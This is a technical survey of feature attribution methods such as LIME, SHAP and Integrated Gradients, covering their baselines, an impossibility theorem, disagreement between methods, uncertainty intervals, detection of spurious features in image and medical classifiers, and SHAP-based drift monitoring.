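LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The regression coefficients are the attributions. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches and replaces a random selection of them with the average of the neighbouring pixels. Written out, it chooses the linear function *g* that minimises

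Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where the sum runs over the altered copies *z*, π(*z*) is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty that keeps *g* simple. The user has to decide how to alter the input and how quickly the weights fall with distance, and the coefficients depend on both choices.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are features, and a value function *v*(*S*) stands for the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i*, among *d* features, is

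φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The factorials have a simple meaning. If the features become known one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average amount by which the output changes when feature *i* arrives.

A loan model might give an applicant a score of 0.2 with no information about the applicant, 0.5 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone and 0.8 with both.

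| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The Shapley values are 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt, which add up to the 0.6 difference between the starting score and the final one. Alone, income would add 0.3 and debt would add 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the model has both features, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them. Both values differ from the effect of removing the feature. For example, withholding the debt figure from the full application would lower the score by 0.3, not 0.2.

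Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. They showed that, once the value function is fixed, only Shapley values meet three requirements together. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score must not fall. LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these. Lundberg and Lee found other weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values, and the resulting method is KernelSHAP. It needs only a sample of the feature sets, whose number doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features.

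### What the case is compared with

The uniqueness proof does not specify the value function, and a trained model usually cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so the analyst has to choose a baseline to supply the missing values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common baselines: all zeros, the population average, records drawn from the training data, or a specially made reference such as a blurred copy of the image.

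The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's SHAP score. For a linear model with independent features, this score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and the baseline average. Suppose each £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to a credit score and an applicant earns £40,000. Income's SHAP score is +0.10 if the baseline is all applicants, who average £30,000, but −0.15 if it is approved applicants, who average £55,000. Both SHAP scores are correct, and in both cases another £1,000 of income would raise the credit score by 0.01. An auditor who receives a SHAP chart without its baseline can't tell which comparison it shows.

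Correlated features raise a further question, because there are two reasonable ways to fill in what is missing. The interventional version draws the missing features from the baseline population without regard to the known ones. The conditional version draws them from people who share the known values:

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*ₛ, *X*_rest)] (interventional)

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ] (conditional)

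A hypothetical model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and does not use the mortgage field. Half the population has a high income, and exactly those people have mortgages. For a person with both, the attributions divide the increase from the average output of 0.5 to this person's output of 1. The interventional version gives income 0.5 and the mortgage 0, because knowing about the mortgage does not change the expected output. In the conditional version, having a mortgage implies a high income, so either feature alone raises the expected output to 1, and each gets 0.25.

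The interventional score correctly shows an auditor that the program does not read the mortgage field, whereas the conditional score would wrongly suggest that it does. But computing the interventional score requires running the model on records that combine a high income with no mortgage, which do not occur in this population. A more complicated model may behave oddly on such records, and this would affect the scores of real people. The conditional method avoids these records and shows what information about a person the output reflects, including information that arrives through other fields. It is harder to compute, however, because the analyst must estimate how every group of features depends on every other.

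The conditional and interventional versions agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation, but several of their approximations assume independence, which gives the interventional one. Values labeled "SHAP" in a report could therefore be either version.

### When a negative score points the wrong way

People often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would lead to a better result, a task that researchers call recourse. An auditor wants to know whether changing a suspected spurious feature would alter the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the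 measured survival benefit.

Even in a model with one feature, a negative attribution does not mean that lowering the feature will raise the output. Let *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x*, with the case at *x* = 1 and the baseline at −1. Completeness fixes the feature's score at *f*(1) − *f*(−1) = 0 − 2 = −2, so every complete method must return that number. But the slope at *x* = 1 is 2*x* − 1 = +1, so the output rises to 0.11 at *x* = 1.1 and falls to −0.09 at *x* = 0.9.

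Between the baseline and the case, the curve drops from 2 to −0.25 and then starts to rise. The −2 is the net change over the whole distance, but the applicant is asking only about the next step. The gradient at *x* = 1 is +1, and an unpenalised LIME regression on points spread evenly around *x* = 1 gives the same value.

Bilodeau and colleagues also put the rate of wrong signs at between a quarter and a half when the model is *ax*ⁿ − *x* and *a* varies at random. For example, suppose *n* = 2, *a* follows a standard normal distribution, and the baseline population has values that average 0 and squares that average 0.75. The score at *x* = 1 then has the wrong sign whenever *a* is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

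### The impossibility theorem

The general result covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as before, except that the baseline can be a whole population, and the scores then add up to the output minus the population's average output. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if the method were applied to its function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

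The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The possible models must include functions that behave in any specified way inside that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size built from ReLU units, a standard component, can represent such functions.

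Bilodeau and colleagues then frame the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income near this applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the attribution and decides whether to reject the null. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all models that fit the hypothesis in question. The theorem states that

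specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the model and rejects the null with a fixed probability, say by tossing a coin, already achieves equality. So no rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that a user cannot tell apart. Near the applicant's income, one model's output rises and the other's falls. Outside that neighbourhood, the proof bends each curve until its average over the baseline equals its value at the applicant, so completeness gives income a score of zero in both models. Linearity ensures that other features with no effect don't change this. If the user's rule rejects the null with probability *r* when the score is zero, it keeps the null for the rising model with probability 1 − *r* and rejects it for the falling one with probability *r*. The two worst-case figures therefore cannot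 add up to more than 1. The same construction works for any other score and any other pair of local behaviours, including "no effect" and "large effect".

A zero attribution is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature, although Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP always assign zero to a feature that never affects the output.

Several situations fall outside the theorem. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so a user who knows the baseline can recover the slope exactly by dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline. For small enough changes to a feature, the gradient shows with perfect sensitivity and specificity whether the output is sensitive to that feature, but nobody can tell from the gradient alone how small the changes must be. The theorem also doesn't cover features with only two or three possible values. A user may have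 extra knowledge that rules out the models that cause the problem. If a lender has built its model so that the output can never fall as income rises, the direction is known before anyone computes an attribution. But a limit on how steep the model can be doesn't rule out enough models, because the proof still works with gently sloping pieces.

The worst case is also a severe standard, because an auditor examines one particular model that was trained on real data and not designed to defeat the test. Experiments are needed to determine whether attributions do better than guessing on ordinary models.

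### Trained networks and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues used five sets of tabular data, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and took 20 test cases. To find the correct answers, they made 20 altered copies of each case for each feature they tested, moving the feature up or down by up to 10% of its range. For the recourse task, the correct answer was whether the average output was higher when the feature went up or down. For the spurious-feature task, it was whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes in other cases.

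SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zeros to each feature's minimum generally helped, but often not by much. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks and failed on others. On images, every method was near chance.

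The image results are less informative than the tabular results because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature. A single pixel rarely matters to a classifier, and a radiologist looks at regions of a heat map. Tests that plant a known false cue in the training images are closer to how a radiologist uses the map. The tabular results are harder to dismiss because people want to change individual fields in a loan application.

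The better performance of local methods fits the theory. Both tasks concern the model's behaviour near one case. A gradient measures that behaviour, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients mix it with the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. Those two methods would have an advantage in explaining why an applicant's score differs from the average, but the experiments did not test this.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to query the model directly. To find out whether a feature affects the output, change it, run the model again and look. If the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, they show that *n* random queries within a range δ will detect an effect of size ε with

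sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

and will never raise a false alarm. With *L* = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number grows exponentially when several features may act together. For ten pixels that form a watermark, the paper estimates about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

The 20,000 queries are fewer than the about 50,000 combinations used to compute SHAP for one case on the tabular data in the same experiments, which averaged over 100 background records and 500 sets of features. SHAP scores every feature, while the 20,000 queries are used to test one question about one group of pixels, but the result comes with a guarantee. An outside auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can run these queries as well as the developer can.

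Direct querying also has limits. The guarantee depends on *L*, which an auditor seldom knows for a deployed model. As with interventional SHAP, the auditor also has to decide which changes are realistic, since raising someone's income without changing their tax payments produces a record that no real applicant would submit. A query measures only how the model responds to a change, not how the change would affect the person. For example, a model may give a higher score to applicants with more savings accounts, but opening another account won't make anyone more likely to repay.

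### Why methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several attribution methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They paid most attention to the top features, their order and their signs. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

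Attribution methods can rank features differently even when each is computed correctly. If a model computes 3*a* + *b*, and a case has *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, the gradients are 3 and 1, so *a* ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 3 and 10, so *b* ranks first. The gradient measures the effect of adding one unit to a feature, whereas Integrated Gradients measures the effect of the feature's whole change from the baseline.

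Krishna and colleagues found this division in their experiments. On records of criminal defendants, gradients and SmoothGrad agreed closely with each other, as did Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value, but the two groups disagreed strongly. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same patches of each picture, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

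When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting attributions, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This would reduce some of the confusion for users, but agreement is not evidence that a score is right for the purpose. In the *x*² − *x* example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give −2. It is more useful to decide whether the question is about a small change, a removed feature or a comparison with other people, and then choose the method that computes it.

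### Why equally accurate models disagree

Suppose a dataset records both income and income tax, and either one determines the other. One model predicts loan repayment using only income, and a second uses only tax. Their predictions are identical for every real person, but an interventional attribution gives all the credit to income in the first model and to tax in the second. Both attributions are faithful because the models use different fields, but neither should be treated as a fact about why people repay their loans.

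*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how common such differences are by training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and comparing their SHAP rankings on cases where all five predicted the same class. The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. The main explanation is that a tree can give extra weight to a combination of features, such as education together with experience, while a linear model has to spread that effect over the separate features.

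Two details make the finding less surprising. Models that predict the same class may still give it very different probabilities, say 55% and 95%, and then their attributions ought to differ. The regression was also less accurate, averaging 79.2% against about 82% for the trees.

Thackshanaramana uses these comparisons to build an agreement score for each case, defined as the average rank correlation over all pairs of models. The study tested the score by computing it from four models and checking the ranking against a held-out fifth. The attributions matched the held-out model's 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. A developer who has trained several candidate models could use the score to find cases where the attributions depend on which candidate happened to be chosen, and send them to a person.

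Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees, and the cut-offs come from the same data as the test. The paper is a single-author preprint, and preprints do not require peer review. A high score shows only that the models agree, and they may all make the same mistake, as the members of a deep ensemble can.

Retraining the same type of model can also change its attributions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. When two such features are interchangeable, some training runs will favour one and some the other. Any ranking of the two must then change between runs, contradict some of the models, or declare a tie. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP importances over 25 or more retrained models and accepting ties.

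This work is also a preprint, by three independent researchers, and deserves some caution. It describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. A computer has checked its proofs, but not whether their assumptions hold for real models. The work concerns global rankings, which average a feature's importance over many cases, so the 68% is not a rate for individual predictions. Its core argument is still simple and convincing, and it matters most to anyone who uses a ranking to draw conclusions about the world.

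An auditor of one deployed model needs that model's own attributions, not an average over retrained models, because the other 24 models are not used to decide loans. However, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues prove in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* that if the deployed system itself averages the outputs of several models, its Shapley values are exactly the average of theirs. A lender that deploys such an ensemble can therefore have attributions that change less when the models are retrained and are still faithful to the system in use.

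Shaikhina and colleagues also describe an insurance company that used attributions to help choose between equally accurate models. For some drivers, candidate models that used driving history gave past accidents a negative score, as if they lowered the risk of a claim. The data scientist and a domain expert found this implausible and chose a model without those features. In use, it rated a higher proportion of new customers as low risk. The true outcomes would not be known for months, so the company withdrew the model without ever learning whether it was wrong. A few direct queries to the rejected models would have shown whether an extra accident lowered the predicted risk, which a negative score relative to a baseline does not establish.

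### What an interval around an attribution measures

An attribution can come with an error bar, and its meaning depends on what the analyst varied to get it.

KernelSHAP and LIME use random samples, so running them twice on the same model gives slightly different scores. An interval for this sampling error narrows as the number of samples grows. Methods that compute Shapley values exactly, as some do for tree-based models, have no sampling error.

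Other intervals show how much the scores change when the model is retrained. Shaikhina and colleagues retrained tree-based models and neural networks on different subsets of the data and recorded the variance of each attribution. On US census records, the variance of exact Shapley values was more than five times as high for cases where the models' predictions disagreed unusually strongly as for the rest. For Integrated Gradients it was about twice as high, and for SmoothGrad it did not rise. We should expect some link with complete methods, because their scores must add up to the prediction minus the baseline. If the predictions differ between models, the scores usually have to differ too. High epistemic uncertainty is therefore a reason to distrust a prediction's attributions as well as the prediction.

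In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) aim at a third target, the attribution that the best possible model would have. A scientist who uses a model to learn which features matter in nature wants this attribution. The paper tests several intervals on data simulated from a known model. Two of the three features had a correlation of 0.99, and the intervals were meant to have 95% coverage.

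| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on resampled data | 51% | 0.25 |
| Worst-case statistical bound | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian posterior | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal, using simulated models | 96% | 1.05 |

Retraining gave the narrowest intervals, but they missed the true attribution about half the time, because retrained models can all be wrong in the same direction. The conformal method, which resembles simulation-based calibration, draws a model from the prior, simulates data from it, trains a new model on those data and records how far the new model's attribution is from that of the drawn model. Both this method and the Bayesian interval need a prior. When Marx and colleagues gave the prior the wrong mean, coverage of the Bayesian interval fell to 75%, while the conformal interval became slightly wider than necessary and still had 99% coverage. For a neural network,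 nobody knows what a good prior over millions of parameters would be.

An auditor of a particular loan model needs the first kind of interval, which covers sampling error, and can often shrink its width to zero. The score of −2 for *x*² − *x* has no sampling error, but an applicant who used it to decide whether to raise or lower *x* would still move in the wrong direction.

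## Whether attributions reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature

An auditor can look for a spurious feature, such as a hospital's mark, in a model's heat maps to see whether the model relies on it. Researchers have exposed several shortcuts this way. In controlled tests, however, heat maps were more useful for confirming a suspected shortcut than for finding an unsuspected one, and they sometimes highlighted a spurious feature that the model did not use.

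### Shortcuts that heat maps exposed

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers on these photographs, a neural network and an older design called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were good at finding horses, with an average precision of 82% for the neural network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the horse photographs above the rest, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect either one.

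The team computed heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method divides the classifier's output among the units of each layer in turn, from the last layer back to the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The people who compiled the collection had not noticed the tags.

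When the team then removed the tag from the photographs, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. The team had used the heat map to choose what to edit, and the edits showed that the tag affected the classifier's label. The test scores did not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs.

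Inspecting heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that groups similar maps together. Among the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses, it found four groups, which highlighted the horse and rider, the hurdles of a showjumping course, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. Among the neural network's maps for aeroplanes, it found some that highlighted the borders of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. People had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this.

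The padding example is good evidence that attributions can reveal a feature nobody suspected. But finding it required a collection of images with the artefact, and a person still had to recognise that one group of attribution maps made no sense.

Attributions also helped expose shortcuts in medical models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The models seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers collected the training images, calling it a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. For example, if most of the positive X-rays come from one hospital and most of the negative ones from another, anything that identifies the hospital also predicts the diagnosis.

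The failure at new hospitals supports what the attributions suggested. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that DeGrave and colleagues also used generative networks, which can show what differs between the classes by redrawing an X-ray so that it resembles those of the other class. DeGrave and colleagues warn that good results on outside data would not have ruled out reliance on the wrong feature. If two hospitals mark their X-rays of sick patients in the same way, a model that relies on the mark will do well at both.

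Researchers can also look for a shortcut in the data without using the diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one suspected shortcut, such as differences in image sharpness. If a network trained to detect only sharpness can separate the COVID-19 X-rays from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This test shows only that a model could use a shortcut, so researchers still have to check whether a particular model does.

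### How researchers test attribution methods

A few successes do not show how often heat maps fail, because researchers cannot report shortcuts they did not find. To measure reliability, they need to know what a correct attribution would be.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues described a minimal test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. The randomized network has learned nothing, so if its heat map still looks like the trained network's, the map mostly reflects the input image and can't help an auditor find out what the trained network learned. A method can pass this test and still highlight the wrong pixels, because passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

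Deletion tests check whether a model uses the features that an attribution scores highest. The tester removes those features, runs the model again and measures how far the output falls. A large fall suggests that the model uses them. But a photograph with its highest-scoring pixels blacked out looks like nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by retraining. The tester deletes the top-scoring pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy it loses. The new model has therefore been trained on images with the same kind of gaps. However, the test no longer evaluates the original model. Suppose a lender's model uses income and the records also contain income tax. After the tester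 deletes income, the new model can use tax instead and lose no accuracy, so a correct attribution to income would fail the test.

Synthetic data avoid this because the experimenter chooses the rule that generates them. If the outcomes depend on only two of ten features, the other eight should get scores near zero. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites one such study, in which attribution methods often gave credit to irrelevant features even in simple settings. However, the experimenter knows only how the data were generated. A trained model may predict the outcome differently, and a faithful attribution would then differ from the rule.

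Planting a spurious feature in real training data comes closest to an auditor's problem. The experimenter adds a mark to the images of one class and trains a model. Before looking at any heat map, the experimenter confirms that the model relies on the mark by checking that adding it to other images changes the prediction. The weakness is that planted marks tend to appear more consistently within a class than natural ones. In PASCAL VOC, only a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, whereas an experimenter may mark every image of a class.

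### Known and unknown spurious features

Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The models estimated bone age from the hand X-rays, and the researchers put the tag on the images of children before puberty. They used a small six-layer network and a larger standard one, ResNet-50.

They classed a model as spurious if adding the planted feature to images of other classes changed its prediction to the class associated with that feature more than 85% of the time. A normal model's prediction changed less than 10% of the time for each of the three features. They then compared heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted feature, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. They treated values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values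 above 0.75 as high.

The table gives results for images with the tag. The first figure in each pair is for a model that relied on the tag, and the second is for a normal model. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
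| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first figures show that heat maps can highlight a visible tag when a model uses it. The second figures are nearly as high, and for dog breeds the normal model's gradient map was the closer match. An auditor who saw a highlighted tag on a dog photograph would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. Some of this similarity may come from the blank areas that most heat maps share, but that would not explain why the two kinds of model scored so similarly.

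The results were worse for the blurred background, where every method performed poorly even though the experimenters knew what to look for. A heat map shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters. If it highlights the grass behind a dog, the model may be responding to the grass's colour, presence or sharpness. The COVIDx study found a sharpness shortcut by testing for that property directly.

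A spurious feature is hardest for an auditor to detect when nobody suspects it and the available images don't contain it. To simulate this case, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of spurious and normal models on ordinary images without the tag. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. It was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop, so its maps looked much the same whether or not the model was flawed. They conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown spurious feature.

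The similarity figures alone do not support so strong a conclusion. Values around 0.4 are low on the scale used, so three of the four methods did produce different maps for the two kinds of model. The difference might still be useless to an auditor, who has no normal model for comparison and would not know that an odd-looking map meant a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, in contrast, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features, and proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation. Both positions can be right if the maps contain traces of the problem that software could detect and people overlook, as happened with the padding around the aeroplanes.

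Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants about possible spurious features. The explanations included heat maps, lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

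| Participants saw | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Heat maps lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, but 3 is neutral and would not stop anyone from deploying the model. The only participants who rejected it were those who knew about possible spurious features and saw concept scores. Concept scores require the user to name the concept in advance, so they can't reveal a spurious feature the user doesn't suspect.

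These experiments used image classifiers whose designs were already old in 2022, and a medical specialist might notice things the participants missed. When an auditor already suspects that a model relies on a visible feature, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attributions for the class associated with that feature, on images that contain it. Based on their table, the auditor should also run the same images through a model known not to use the feature, or edit the feature out.

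### When a heat map and an expert disagree

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps on chest X-rays with regions that radiologists had marked, and every heat-map method they tested located disease less accurately than radiologists did. This is a good reason not to use heat maps to locate disease, but the maps may still be faithful, because the models may have relied on pixels outside the marked regions.

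Lapuschkin and colleagues used a similar comparison to judge the classifier instead of the heat map. They divided the average pixel score outside the box around an object by the average inside it, and treated a high ratio as a sign that the classifier relied on context. The Fisher vector classifier, for example, mostly recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on land. Studies can therefore treat a mismatch between the heat map and the object as evidence against either the attribution method or the model.

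Editing the image can test whether the heat map shows what the model relied on. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% probability of pneumonia and the heat map highlights a mark in the corner, far from the region a radiologist would examine. The auditor replaces the mark with ordinary background. If the probability falls to 30%, the model relied on the mark and the heat map was right. If the probability stays near 90%, the heat map was probably misleading. The auditor also makes the same edit in an empty corner to check that the replacement patch does not itself affect the model.

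Removing the mark may not reveal its influence, because the model may also identify the hospital from the sharpness of the image, and the probability could then stay high without the mark. Adding the mark to X-rays of healthy patients would reveal its influence, which is why the horse study's second edit, on the car, was useful. The auditor can repeat both edits on many images, as in the direct queries of the previous section.

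A heat map that agrees with the expert is also weak evidence that a model relies on the right feature. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux in which one network picks out the lungs and a second classifies the X-ray. The heat maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but the experiments still showed bias from the database. The paper does not treat these findings as contradictory, and they need not be. A difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines affects the lungs as well as the corners of the image, so a model can be biased by contrast even when its heat map highlights the lungs.

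### Attributions as an alarm for changing data

Attributions can also help an operator notice that a model has begun to meet different data, even when no outcomes are available. An operator could compare the inputs directly, but the alarm would then go off for changes that do not affect the model. Comparing the predictions avoids this but misses changes that cancel out. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare SHAP values instead. Their detector works as follows:

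1. Train the model and compute SHAP values for a set of validation cases from the same population as the training data.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new cases.
3. Train a second classifier to tell, from the SHAP values alone, whether a case is old or new.
4. Measure that classifier's AUROC on cases it has not seen. A value well above 0.5 is a warning.

If the second classifier is a logistic regression, its coefficients show which features have changed in their effect on the model.

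Comparing SHAP values can reveal changes in the inputs that comparing predictions misses. Suppose a model computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, with *x*₁ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *x*₂ between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the sums have the same distribution as before, so an alarm based on predictions doesn't go off. The SHAP values do change, because *x*₁ now contributes more and *x*₂ less. A change in the distribution of predictions, however, always changes the distribution of SHAP values too, because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant.

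In another experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product of two independent features and then gave the features a correlation of 0.2. Each feature on its own had the same distribution as before, and standard tests on 50,000 samples found no difference (*p* = 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the SHAP values did find a difference, with *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A test of both inputs together could also have detected the change, but it would also have flagged changes in features that the model does not use.

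Whether SHAP avoids those false alarms depends on the version. In the researchers' example, the unused feature was independent of the others, so it got a score of zero. Conditional SHAP, which they used for linear models, can give a nonzero score to an unused feature that is correlated with a used one, like the mortgage field in the previous section. A change in how many applicants have mortgages could set off the alarm even if the model doesn't use that field.

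One study used US census data to train a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to people across the country in 2018. Its detector measured the smallest change for California and the largest for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the change. An operator could use these results to decide which population to examine first.

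The detector can't show whether the model's accuracy has fallen. Mougan and colleagues state that it misses changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, such as when earlier treatment lowers the rate of sepsis. It also misses a spurious feature that was there from the start. If a hospital's mark affects the predictions equally in the validation data and the new data, the two sets of SHAP values look the same. The detector would flag a change only when the model moved to a hospital with different marks.

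*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labelled Truth Data* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) applies the same detector to two social groups instead of two periods. If a classifier can predict an applicant's group from the SHAP values, the lender's model treats the groups differently in some way. That is a reason to investigate, but a difference in income alone could produce it.

### Combining attributions with uncertainty estimates

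Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, try to predict the loss of accuracy itself. They train a model many times on random resamples of the data and build a prediction interval from the spread of the models' predictions for a new case and their typical error on cases left out of training. Wider intervals are meant to indicate larger errors. To find the cause, they train a second model to predict the uncertainty from the input features, then compute SHAP values for that model to see which features drive the uncertainty.

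Their test used real outcomes. They sorted a dataset by one feature, trained on the middle third and applied the model to the whole dataset, so the outer thirds contained values outside the training range. They report that interval width tracked the model's error better than earlier monitoring methods did. The study covers numerical predictions from small and medium-sized tables. The second part of the interval is one overall estimate, so only the first part varies from case to case. As a result, the intervals, like the spread of a deep ensemble, do not widen for errors that all the models share.

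A high uncertainty estimate might also be a reason to withhold an explanation. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose giving no explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high. When epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, they show the user a counterfactual, which is the most similar training case with a different label. When both are low, they show feature attributions.

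The reasoning is that high aleatoric uncertainty usually means the case lies in a region where the classes mix. A small change in the input can then change the attributions a lot, but a case with the other label is close by. As expected, when aleatoric uncertainty rose in the experiments, SHAP values became less stable under small changes to the input, and counterfactuals came closer to the case.

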